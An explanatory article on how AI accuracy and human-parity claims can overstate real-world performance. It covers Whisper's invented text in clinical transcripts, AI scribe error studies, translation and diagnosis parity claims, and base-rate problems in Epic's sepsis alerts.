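# Overconfidence in AI accuracy claims, and error budgets for systems built on models

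## How a vendor's accuracy figure enters other systems

An accuracy claim is a vendor's public statement about how often its AI model is right, or how the model compares with people who do the same task. Most organisations that build products on large models use one that another company trained, and they tend to adopt that company's accuracy claim even when nobody has measured the model on the new product's work. Overconfidence can come from a vendor that claims more than its tests support, or from a buyer that expects more than the vendor claimed. For this situation, engineers who build reliable services from unreliable parts have the error budget, a stated limit on how often the whole system may fail.

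The vendor makes the model, the integrator builds it into a product or workflow, and the user works with that product or workflow. The person affected bears the consequences when an output is wrong, often without having seen the output or chosen the tool. In a doctor's surgery, the vendor might be an AI laboratory, the integrator a maker of note-taking software, the user a doctor, and the person affected a patient. The roles can overlap. For example, a hospital that connects a purchased product to its records system is also doing some integration.

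Accuracy is the share of outputs that are right, and the error rate is the share that are wrong. Both depend on a prior decision about what counts as one output and what counts as wrong, and people who decide differently can report very different rates for the same model. A benchmark is a fixed set of test inputs with agreed answers, on which researchers compare models. Speech recognition has a measure of its own, the word error rate:

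WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the software got wrong, D the number it dropped, I the number it added, and N the number of words in a correct transcript. If the software gets six words wrong, drops two and adds two, and the correct transcript has 200 words, the word error rate is 5%.

### One model, two descriptions

On 21 September 2022, OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, and let anyone download it. The announcement, *Introducing Whisper* (2022), claimed that Whisper "approaches human level robustness and accuracy on English speech recognition". OpenAI also said there that it hoped developers would use Whisper to add voice interfaces to many more applications.

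The claim was based on a real but small test. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, sent 25 recordings to five professional transcription services and compared the results with Whisper's. The services that used only human transcribers had word error rates a fraction of a percentage point lower than Whisper's, which leaves open what "human-level" should mean. On the benchmarks in the same paper, Whisper's word error rate ranged from 2.7% on clearly read audiobooks to 36.4% on meetings recorded through a distant microphone. The paper also lists "complete hallucination", a transcript entirely unrelated to the audio, as a limitation. In AI generally, a hallucination is fluent output with no basis in the input or in fact.

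OpenAI also published a model card, a short document that sets out a model's intended uses and known weaknesses. A copy for a later version of Whisper is on the Hugging Face page where developers download that version. In the card, OpenAI recommends against use in "high-risk domains like decision-making contexts" and strongly recommends that anyone deploying Whisper first test it in their own setting. OpenAI also warns that transcripts may contain words nobody spoke. The news site The Decoder repeated this warning when it covered the release.

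OpenAI attributes the invented words to Whisper transcribing the sound and predicting the likely next word at the same time. On that account, Whisper can keep predicting words when the audio provides little information. These inventions are harder to spot than mishearings. A reader who sees "orchestra violence" will probably work out that the speaker said "orchestra violins", but a plausible sentence that nobody said contains no such clue. Word error rate counts both kinds of mistake the same way, so ten invented words in a 1,000-word transcript add one percentage point, as ten misheard words would.

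### What an outside test found

The first large outside test of these inventions, *Careless Whisper* by Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, appeared in June 2024. It used recorded interviews with 437 people from AphasiaBank, a research archive. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and the rest formed a control group. The researchers cut nearly 40 hours of audio into 13,140 segments of about a sentence each and ran every segment through Whisper twice, in April and May 2023. Invented text tends to change between runs while real words stay the same, so they flagged segments where the two transcripts differed by several words and Whisper had produced more text than the speaker had. They then checked those segments by hand.

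The researchers confirmed invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4%. These segments produced 312 transcripts with invented text across the two runs, and the researchers judged 38% of those transcripts harmful. Some described violence, while others contained made-up names, relationships or illnesses, imitated a broadcaster, or pointed the reader to a website. One speaker had said only that a boy was going to take an umbrella, but the transcript added a "terror knife" and the killing of a number of people. The harmful group also includes stray lines such as "Thank you for watching!", so 38% is not the share that would mislead a doctor.

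Whisper invented text in 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia, compared with 1.2% for the control group. Pauses seem to be the main reason. Silence or background noise took up 41% of the audio from speakers with aphasia and 15% of the control group's, and Whisper was more likely to invent text in segments with a larger share of silence. Koenecke and colleagues suspect that very old people and non-native speakers face the same risk.

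The 1.4% is probably an undercount, because the search missed any invented text that was identical in both runs. It also dates from early 2023. OpenAI updated Whisper that November, and when the researchers reran the 187 segments in December, Whisper still invented text in 12 of them, down from an average of 156 per run in the spring. Rival products from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and others produced nothing comparable on the same segments, but the researchers had picked those segments because Whisper had failed on them, which biases the comparison against Whisper.

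An error rate per sentence can also look much smaller than the error rate a user experiences. *Psychotic Whisper*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, calculates that if 1% of segments contain errors, independently of one another, only 0.99^100, or about 37%, of 100-segment interviews will have no errors. A commenter there objected that errors probably cluster in noisy recordings. If a tenth of the recordings held all the errors, 90% of interviews would have none at the same average rate. A reader can't tell from the 1% average alone whether the errors are independent or clustered.

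### From the model card to the clinic

Over 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had meanwhile started using a Whisper-based tool from Nabla, according to Burke and Schellmann's (2024) Associated Press investigation, *OpenAI’s transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say*. Nabla had adapted the model to medical language to transcribe and summarise consultations, and estimated that the tool had handled 7 million visits.

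Schellmann is also an author of *Careless Whisper*, so the two works are not independent. The investigation's most alarming figures come from individuals with no common definition of an error. One researcher, for instance, found invented text in eight of every ten transcripts he inspected. The reporting does show how widely the model had spread, but it could not show how many of the 7 million notes were wrong, because Nabla's tool erased the original audio.

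Nabla's chief technology officer, Martin Raison, gave "data safety reasons" for the deletion, a reasonable concern with recordings of confidential medical conversations. The company added that it knew Whisper could hallucinate, was working on the problem, and required clinicians to edit and approve each note. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, was unpersuaded: "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth." OpenAI replied that it continually studies how to reduce hallucinations and uses feedback in its updates. Andrea Fox's *OpenAI's general purpose speech recognition model is flawed, researchers say* includes a fuller reply, in which OpenAI pointed out that its policies prohibit certain high-stakes uses of the Whisper service it runs, and that the model card recommends against high-risk uses of the downloadable version.

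The warning was a prohibition for customers of OpenAI's own service but only a recommendation for people who downloaded the model. It could weaken further when another company resold the model. Microsoft offers Whisper in its cloud catalogue, and the description on its *openai-whisper-large* page, a summary written by ChatGPT, includes the statement that the model "should be used with caution in high-risk domains". That wording allows such use, whereas OpenAI's model card had advised against it.

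Once Nabla had adapted the model, OpenAI's published error rates no longer described the product, which could have been more or less accurate than the original. The hospitals were badly placed to measure its accuracy themselves. Kellie Owens, a population-health researcher at New York University, said in Healthcare Brew's *OpenAI's transcription tool Whisper makes up words patients have never said* that health systems have very little control over tools they did not build. The doctor had only the finished note and a memory of the conversation. OpenAI had asked for testing in the particular setting, but that requires someone who has both the recordings and the notes, and nobody had both after the recordings were deleted.

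### How accurate AI note-taking is now

Whisper's 2023 error rate is a poor guide to the AI scribes doctors use at the end of 2026. AI scribes transcribe a consultation and summarise it in a draft clinical note, so errors can enter at either step. Newer models have also been released since 2023.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a study at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 volunteer physicians tried an AI scribe in July and August 2024 and rated a sample of their own draft notes. Of 356 drafts, 18% left out something the physician would have included, and 11.5% contained a hallucination. In 5.3%, the physician saw an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. About two-thirds of the drafts had no faults.

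In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) used a stricter method and got a worse figure. They ran the same 142 consultations, none with a real patient, through three commercial scribes, mostly in August 2026. One AI model searched the notes for errors, and a panel of models then tried to refute each error it reported. Of 565 notes, 31.3% contained at least one error that survived this check. Two of the three scribes recorded physical examinations in their notes of telephone consultations. Two clinicians, working blind on separate samples, upheld 32 of the 33 surviving errors they saw. The scribes had no access to patient records, which many would have in practice. Excluding the invented identities and dates that a record would have supplied correctly lowers the rate to 24.8%.

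Fox and colleagues then re-reviewed a fifth of the notes under different standards of proof, and the share with an error ranged from 28% to 97%. The "one note in three" figure therefore depends partly on the reviewers' instructions. The lead author is affiliated with Composo, an AI-evaluation company that has some interest in showing that measurement is hard, but the team released its prompts and all its findings for others to check. The unit of measurement matters just as much. Fox and colleagues also cite per-sentence figures from *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Pimenta, 2025), which has ties to the scribe maker Tortus AI. It reports hallucinations in 1.47% of note sentences and omissions of 3.45% of transcript sentences. A vendor quoting the 1.47% and a critic quoting the 31.3% could both be telling the truth.

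Human notes contain errors too, but AI notes did worse in two comparisons. In one vendor's study that Fox and colleagues review, raters found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. In the other, thirty blinded raters scored eleven AI scribes below eighteen human note-takers on every measure of quality. Doctors still have reasons to use AI notes. *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a randomised trial of two scribes in which measures of physician burnout improved, although clinically significant inaccuracies continued.

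Buyers have not always given accuracy much weight. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) covers the approval of 20 AI scribe vendors for the Canadian province's doctors. According to Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026), the tests used two simulated consultations, and all 20 vendors had some problem with accuracy. Nine fabricated information and 12 recorded the wrong drug, yet accuracy had made up only 4% of a vendor's score. Will Falk, a consultant, objected in Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) that the tests were several years old and that better systems had appeared since. That is a fair point about the products, but it does not justify the scoring. The responsible minister, Stephen Crawford, told reporters that doctors make the final decisions, according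 to CP24 (2026), but the auditor had found that nothing required those doctors to confirm they had checked the notes. Errors have also appeared outside simulations in England, where the patients' body Healthwatch found scribes getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in health service records, according to Stanciuc's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (2026).

### Claims, trust and limits

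Commentary on cases like these tends to run together three failures that have different causes and different cures.

A claim is overstated when the vendor's evidence does not support it. OpenAI's statement that Whisper "approaches human level" is a borderline case. It reasonably described the average word error rate on 25 English recordings. The test did not include hospital conversations or measure what kinds of mistakes Whisper made, but OpenAI's wording did little to keep readers from assuming that the claim covered them. The vendor is responsible for narrowing the wording or broadening the test, regardless of how the law treats the other parties.

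People can trust a system too much even when the vendor's accuracy claim is fair. Suppose the vendor of an AI scribe truthfully reports that 95% of its notes contain no serious error, and a doctor who signs 20 notes a day decides not to read them. The doctor will sign, on average, one note with a serious error every working day. The doctor relied too much on the figure, and a more accurate figure would not have prevented that.

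The remaining failure is a system with no limit on error. Even if the accuracy claim is fair and the doctor reads every draft skeptically, some errors will get through, and the clinic may never have decided how many it will accept, how to count them, or what to do when there are too many. The error rate could then rise from one note in a thousand to one in fifty without triggering any response. Nabla required a clinician to approve each note, which is a safeguard but doesn't limit how many errors get past the clinician. With the audio gone, even a hospital that set a limit would have had no recordings to check whether its notes stayed within it.

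## What a claim of human-level accuracy asserts

OpenAI wrote that Whisper approached human level without specifying which humans it meant or what they were doing. A complete claim would be that, on inputs drawn from distribution D and scored by metric M, the system does no worse than human group H working under conditions C. Changing one of these four things can often change the result of the comparison.

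D is the collection of inputs, with the frequency of each kind (it has nothing to do with the D for dropped words in the word error rate). M is the rule that turns an output into a score, including who or what does the scoring. H is the group of people in the comparison. C covers how those people worked, such as how long they had, what they could look up and whether they could ask a colleague. In symbols:

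E[M(x, s(x))] ≥ E[M(x, h(x))]

Here x is an input from D, s(x) is the system's output, and h(x) is the output of a person from H working under C. E[ ] is the average over many inputs and, on the right-hand side, also over many people. For a measure like word error rate, where lower is better, the inequality is reversed.

Suppose a vendor advertises its software for sorting customers' emails as better than human. The first row of this invented table describes the vendor's test, and each later row changes one thing about that test.

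| Test | Software | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Routine emails, share sorted correctly, temporary staff, 200 emails an hour | 94% | 92% |
| Change D: complaints instead of routine emails | 78% | 85% |
| Change M: share of urgent emails flagged | 80% | 90% |
| Change H: staff with five years' experience | 94% | 96% |
| Change C: 50 emails an hour | 94% | 95% |

The advertisement is true for only the first of the five rows, although all five use the same software. A buyer with experienced staff or many complaints would do worse by switching.

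### Speech recognition and the careful transcriber

In 2016 Microsoft announced that its speech recogniser had matched professional transcribers on Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone calls. Microsoft had measured a word error rate of 5.9% for people, and its system had the same rate. Other researchers then measured human error again, using a more elaborate process with several transcribers, and got 5.1%. Microsoft noted in 2017 that this fitted earlier research, in which people agreed more closely on the exact words when they took more care.

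The gap of 0.8 percentage points amounts to eight words in a 1,000-word call. This change in C alone was enough to put the 2016 system behind people again. Microsoft accepted the lower figure and announced in 2017 that an improved system had also reached 5.1%.

Human error rates depend on how carefully people transcribe, so 5.1% and 5.9% can both be correct. A court that pays several people to check each transcript should compare software with the 5.1% figure. An office that would otherwise give its recordings to one hurried typist should probably use a higher error rate than either.

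In the same 2017 announcement, Microsoft listed conditions in which recognisers still fell short of people, including noisy rooms with distant microphones, accented speech, and languages with little training data. These are all changes to D. Five years later, Whisper still did worst on meetings recorded through a distant microphone.

By 2026, speech recognisers have already matched people on clear English recordings, and vendors now compete with each other on accuracy. In the product menu above its diagnosis announcement, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), Microsoft AI advertises its MAI-Transcribe-2 recogniser by its "leading" accuracy scores on FLEURS, a multilingual speech benchmark, and on the rankings of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. These scores compare the recogniser with other software, so they don't show how well it would do against a person in a noisy clinic.

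### Translation and the choice of judges

A recording has more or less one correct transcript, but two good translators can translate the same sentence differently without either being wrong. Somebody therefore has to judge a translation's quality, and that judge is part of M.

In March 2018 Microsoft announced that its researchers had built a system that translated sentences from Chinese news into English as well as a person. The test set held about 2,000 sentences from online newspapers, and outside bilingual evaluators scored the translations. The researchers were fairly careful about the claim. Arul Menezes, who helped lead the project, described the task as a best case, with plenty of training data and the ordinary vocabulary of general news.

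"Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation" defines parity as the absence of a statistically significant difference between the scores for human and machine translations. This definition is testable, but a test with too few translations can miss a real difference. Suppose judges accept 90 of 100 human translations and 85 of 100 machine translations. The 95% confidence interval for the human lead runs from about −4 to +14 percentage points. It includes zero, so the system has "achieved parity". With 2,000 translations of each kind and the same percentages, the interval runs from about 3 to 7 points, and the system no longer meets the definition. Medical researchers address this problem with a non-inferiority test. They name in advance the largest shortfall they would tolerate, say two points, and claim "no worse" only if the whole interval stays within it. With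 100 translations of each kind, the system would fail this test, because the interval includes shortfalls of up to about 14 points.

Microsoft's evaluators made around 2,000 assessments of each system, according to Slator, a news site for the language industry, so the test was not especially small. The choice of human translations (H) made a bigger difference than the test's size. The translations that Microsoft had produced for the study ranked in the top group, level with its best systems. The human translations from the conference that supplied the test set ranked seventh out of nine, level with a system from the Chinese company Sogou. By Microsoft's definition, Sogou's system had therefore also reached parity, but with a different set of translators.

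Two groups of researchers then had people judge Microsoft's published translations again. In *Attaining the Unattainable?*, Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) pointed out that half of the Chinese sentences were English news that the conference organisers had translated into Chinese, so Microsoft's system was translating them back. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, which could make it easier for a machine to translate. Toral and colleagues asked five bilingual people, two of them professional translators, to rank the human version, Microsoft's version and Google's. The evaluators saw up to 503 sentences in their original order, along with the neighbouring sentences. The human translations ranked significantly higher on text first written in Chinese, while Microsoft's ranked slightly, but not significantly, higher on text first written in English.

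The result also depended on the evaluators' training. On the Chinese originals, the professionals gave the human translations a score of 2.25 and Microsoft's 1.20, on a scale derived from their rankings. The three non-professionals, who were language-technology researchers, gave scores of 1.32 and 0.94, and the difference was not significant. The same translations therefore meet Microsoft's definition of parity only when non-professionals judge them. The professionals agreed with each other more often, but there were only two of them and their agreement was modest, at 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.13 for the non-professionals.

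Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk showed professional translators human and machine translations side by side, either as single sentences or as whole documents. According to Slator, the translators had no significant preference when they judged whether single sentences conveyed the right meaning, but strongly preferred the human versions when they saw the whole document. Some errors are visible only across sentences. For example, if a system translates a company's name differently in the first and third paragraphs, each sentence can still look fine on its own.

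Läubli thought the paper's title was "a bit bold", but he did not blame Microsoft, which had followed standard practice in the field. He suggested a title that would have stated the measured result, which was that bilingual people without professional training gave similar scores to isolated sentences from the system and from professional translators.

These experiments tested a system that translated each sentence on its own. The general-purpose language models of 2026 can take in a whole document at once, which removes the handicap that Läubli's group exposed. For ordinary texts in widely used languages, a claim of parity with professionals is far more plausible now than it was in 2018. The old experiments can't confirm or refute that claim, so a buyer would want a new test on its own kind of text, with professional judges who see whole documents.

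### How researchers measure the human side

Microsoft at least measured people and published the data, so others could find the problems. Many benchmark reports give much less. *HumanVQA* (2026) audits the reports behind 101 benchmarks for models that work with images and text. Only 49 give any human baseline, meaning a measured human performance to compare models with. Of those, only one states a time limit for the people, and only one other states their screen resolution. The other 47 state neither, so readers can't tell what C was on those points.

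A 2025 review by Wei and colleagues found similar problems in AI evaluation more widely. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), which Wei co-authored, lists the review's main criticisms: small samples of whoever was easiest to recruit, different questions for people and models, and human scores reported without uncertainty estimates. A low or noisy human score can make a system look superhuman even if the system hasn't improved.

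The answer key can also be wrong. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, gave 117 people questions from nine benchmarks on matters such as irony, social situations and moral permissibility. On average, people agreed with the official answer 69.7% of the time. On a task about whether a remark was supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. The participants moved sliders instead of picking an answer, which may explain some of the disagreement. Even so, a model that scores 90% on such a benchmark may be better than people only at predicting the opinions of whoever wrote the answer key.

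Better reporting would solve part of this problem. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, developers should give the details needed to fill in H and C. They should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, and what resources they could use. They should also report any differences between the human test and the AI test and, if there is no human baseline, explain why.

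Romero and colleagues want something more ambitious, a scale that doesn't depend on whichever people happened to take the test. They take questions with known human success rates from sources such as PISA, the international school assessment, and estimate what share p of the whole world's population would answer each one correctly. The difficulty level of the question is then

L = −log_B(p)

With the base B set to 10, a question that one person in ten can answer has level 1, and a question that one in a hundred can answer has level 2. The researchers estimate B separately for each of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge, so that the same share of people can answer a level 3 question in reasoning as in knowledge. A developer could then report that a model can answer level 4 knowledge questions but only level 2 reasoning questions, which is more informative than "human-level".

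The weak point is p, because nobody has given these tests to a representative sample of humanity. Romero and colleagues have a language model extrapolate from the people who did take them, using facts such as age and schooling. They checked the method by predicting a full sample's results from a subgroup, and the best versions had low errors. That is encouraging, but the extrapolation from a full sample to the whole world remains unchecked. The scale also doesn't measure what most buyers want to know. A hospital choosing diagnostic software cares how it compares with doctors, and software could read X-rays better than 99% of humanity and still be worse than doctors.

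### Microsoft's diagnosis study

In October 2026 Microsoft published a stronger claim than either of its earlier ones. Its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play a panel of five doctors, whose jobs include ranking the possible diagnoses, choosing tests and arguing against the leading diagnosis. In a study in *Science*, MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases, compared with 36% for physicians, and 80% of more typical emergency cases, compared with 47%.

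The hard part of D consists of 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which picks them for difficulty and teaching value. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, explains how those cases were turned into a test. The doctor or AI system starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests until ready to commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model, the gatekeeper, holds the case file and reveals only what the doctor or system asks for. If they order a test that the original doctors never ran, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies and flagged eight as potentially problematic, none of which gave away the diagnosis.

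The metric is the share of cases with a correct final diagnosis. In the 2025 version, another language model compared each diagnosis with the published one and gave it one to five points, using a rubric that physicians wrote. Four points counted as correct, meaning that the main disease was right and treatment would stay largely the same. When physicians graded 112 of the diagnoses, they disagreed with the model's verdict on five, and in four of those they thought the verdict was too strict. The metric therefore seems reliable for what it covers.

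Human-level accuracy at naming the final diagnosis doesn't cover everything a diagnostician does. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes a study by Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues, in which leading models did well at naming the final diagnosis but worse at producing a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. A doctor who wants help thinking of possibilities might care more about that list.

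H consisted of general physicians, each working alone. The 2025 version had 21 of them, 17 in primary care and four in hospitals, with a median of 12 years' experience. They averaged about 20%, and the best scored 41%. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that in practice a generalist might refer such a patient to a specialist. The *Science* study did not include specialist teams either, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

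C attracted the loudest criticism. In the 2025 version, Nori and colleagues barred the physicians from using search engines and other online sources because the cases and their answers are published online. The physicians spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that this took away textbooks, colleagues and other basics of medical practice, and that 21 generalists were too few to support broad conclusions. The *Science* study tested part of this objection. EconoTimes reports that physicians scored 22% without references and 36% with textbooks and online references. References therefore cut MAI-DxO's advantage from nearly four times the physicians' score to a little over twice. It is still unknown whether access to colleagues, or using specialists, would close the remaining gap.

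MAI-DxO's lead over physicians also narrowed on the more typical cases, from 47 percentage points to 33, which is still large. Those cases came from a major database of emergency room admissions, according to The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). Physicians did 11 points better on them than on the journal's puzzles, while MAI-DxO did three points worse. Neither figure measures how the system would do in general practice, where many patients have nothing seriously wrong. The journal cases included no healthy patients, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system would find a disease that wasn't there.

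Stated with all four parts, the claim is that MAI-DxO names the final diagnosis in simulated cases of real illness more accurately than individual generalists who have reference works but no colleagues to consult. This is narrower than the "medical superintelligence" in the title of Microsoft AI's announcement. The result is still remarkable, and the criticism so far gives no reason to doubt it.

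### Two transcribers with the same score

Under this definition, software can match a human's accuracy while making more dangerous errors. Suppose a clinic compares a human transcriber with software. In every ten consultations, or 10,000 words, the human leaves out 300 filler words, such as "um" and "you know", and makes no other mistakes. The software also makes 300 errors. It leaves out 297 filler words and, in one of the ten notes, adds the three words "and start warfarin", which nobody spoke. Warfarin is a blood thinner that can cause dangerous bleeding.

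The software and the human transcriber each made 300 errors in 10,000 words, a word error rate of 3%, so the software is human-level by that measure. If the vendor trains it to keep 50 more of the "ums", its word error rate falls to 2.5%. The vendor can then truthfully advertise it as better than a human transcriber, even though one note in ten still contains a prescription that no doctor gave.

I think M can account for the kind of error without a fifth part in the definition, provided M changes to fit the use. If M is the share of notes with an invented drug, the human scores 0% and the software 10%, so the claim of parity fails. But a single M is rarely enough. A clinic would want the claim to hold for the word error rate and, separately, for each kind of mistake that could hurt someone. Combining these measures into one weighted score is possible, but someone has to decide how many missing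 "ums" are as bad as one invented prescription, and the vendor and the patient may disagree.

Ying and colleagues distinguish a "human-level" system, which matches people's accuracy, from a "human-like" one, which also resembles people in its pattern of errors and uncertainty. The software here is human-level but not human-like. Its mistakes therefore differ from the ones that people checking the notes have learned to look for in human transcripts.

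### When a person is the right comparison

Comparisons with people are still worth making, even though they can go wrong in many ways. Asking only whether a system is accurate enough ignores the alternative, which is usually a person who also makes mistakes. A hospital that rejects any diagnostic tool with a 17% error rate may be leaving its patients to a doctor with a higher error rate.

Many of these claims are now true, and not only in simulations. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarises another *Science* study, in which OpenAI's o1 consistently outperformed physicians on difficult diagnostic reasoning, including on cases from a real emergency department. OpenAI released o1 in 2024, and much stronger models have followed.

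Critics can also misuse the four parts. They can defeat almost any claim of parity by choosing a better H, such as a team of specialists with unlimited time instead of a single specialist. A fair H is the people who would otherwise do the work, under the conditions they would actually have. That may well be a team of specialists at a large teaching hospital, but at a remote clinic it may be one tired generalist with a search engine. For that clinic, the comparison in the MAI-DxO study is, if anything, generous to the humans.

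If the doctor is going to stay, though, the test should be whether the doctor does better with the tool than without it, not whether the tool beats the doctor. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI researchers should put much more effort into testing people and AI systems together. They would keep tests of the system alone, which are cheap and informative, but would also require tests with real participants before a system goes into important use. They also cite an experiment in which making an AI more accurate on its own could make the human–AI team perform worse, because people found the AI's behaviour harder to predict.

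Microsoft's next study, with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, will have real patients interact with MAI-DxO while physicians independently assess the same patients, according to EconoTimes. Replacing simulated cases with real ones is a large improvement in D. But the study will still compare the system with doctors, so it won't show how well doctors would do with the system's help.

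## Why the error rate in use differs from the test score

In its vendor's test, the email-sorting software in the invented example got 6% of routine emails and 22% of complaints wrong. In an office where 40% of the emails are complaints, it gets 0.6 × 6% + 0.4 × 22%, or 12.4%, of them wrong, about twice the rate in the vendor's test. The temporary staff, with error rates of 8% on routine emails and 15% on complaints, would get 10.8% wrong. The software beats the staff, as the vendor claims, only where complaints make up less than about 22% of the emails.

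The 12.4% is an error rate in use, the share of real cases, in a given deployment, in which the output is wrong by that deployment's own standard. It depends on the operational profile, which is the mix of inputs that a deployed system actually meets, with the frequency of each kind. In general,

E = Σ pₖeₖ

where pₖ is the share of inputs that are of kind k, eₖ is the error rate on that kind, and Σ adds up the products for all the kinds. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, use this sum to assess systems built from several AI models. They advise choosing the kinds so that the inputs within each are about equally hard.

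Software engineers have for decades used operational profiles, which describe how often each kind of input occurs in use. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues argue in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) that a benchmark can't replace one, because its makers chose the mix of questions to compare models, not to match any product's users. An integrator can count the kinds of input in its own usage logs, but only once the product has users. Summing the error rates across kinds of input, weighted by frequency, also assumes that each input is independent of earlier ones. The paper therefore excludes long tasks in which an early mistake affects later steps.

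### Alarms about rare events

A change in the mix of cases can matter most when a system looks for something rare. Sensitivity is the share of positive cases that a detector flags, and specificity is the share of negative cases that it doesn't flag. Suppose both are 95%, and 1% of cases are positive. Of 10,000 cases, 100 are positive, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 negative cases, which is another 495. Only 95 of the 590 flagged cases, or about 16%, are positive.

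The general formula, with prevalence as the share of cases that are positive, is

share of alarms that are right = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

If the vendor tests the detector on a set in which half the cases are positive, 95% of its alarms are right. Its overall accuracy is 95% on both the test set and the customer's cases, so the vendor can truthfully call it "95% accurate" even though five in six of the customer's alarms will be false. Only 1% of the customer's cases are positive, so a detector that never raised an alarm would be right in 99% of them. The same arithmetic applies when a school where few pupils cheat uses a detector of AI-written text, such as the one Workado sold.

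### Epic's sepsis predictor

Hospitals have tested one such alarm, for sepsis, unusually often. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The study's main measure was the AUC, the chance that the model gives a patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the study found 0.63. The model raised alerts for 18% of all patients and still missed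 67% of those with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition.

Much of the gap came from different definitions of a right answer. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from the moment a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of American health agencies and discarded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh thought Epic's definition had less clinical meaning, but he did not think its analysis was wrong. The Michigan standard is better for a hospital that wants earlier treatment, since an alert about a patient already on antibiotics comes too late to help.

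Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, which this time supported Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. The original version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same visits. The earlier figure of 0.63 is therefore out of date for Epic's current product, although more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original in August 2025.

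Most alerts from the new version are still false. When the researchers set it to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, depending on the health system. Low prevalence is a large part of the reason. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version, without retraining it, at three hospitals near Boston and found a sensitivity of 62%, a specificity of 87.6% and a prevalence of 3.3%. With these figures, the formula above predicts that about 15% of flagged patients would have sepsis, and 14.5% did. High specificity alone doesn't solve the problem. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a specificity of 95.3% for the original version in two emergency departments, but only 7.6%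 of its alerts were right.

The four-system study also shows why a hospital can't copy another's alert threshold. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if no blood count is available yet, so the 60% excludes patients who became septic in that time. At Michigan they were 30% of all sepsis cases. If they count as missed, the model's sensitivity there falls from 60% to about 42%.

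Rare or new conditions cause a different problem, because a test may contain no examples of them. In April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts because nurses said there were too many, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. The new disease may have made the model less accurate, but the pandemic also left staff with less time to respond, and even correct alerts can disrupt an overstretched ward.

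### Groups that disappear in an average

A model can score well overall but poorly on an important group. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the second version of Epic's model on 198,494 visits to hospitals in Massachusetts. By one common definition of sepsis, its overall AUC was 0.89. Among patients the emergency department admitted to the hospital, who accounted for about three-quarters of the sepsis cases, it was 0.75. The overall figure was higher because two-thirds of the visits were by people the emergency department sent home. Hardly any of them had sepsis, and the model could easily tell them from the seriously ill. The overall AUC also varied with the definition of sepsis, from 0.85 to 0.94 across three official or widely used ones.

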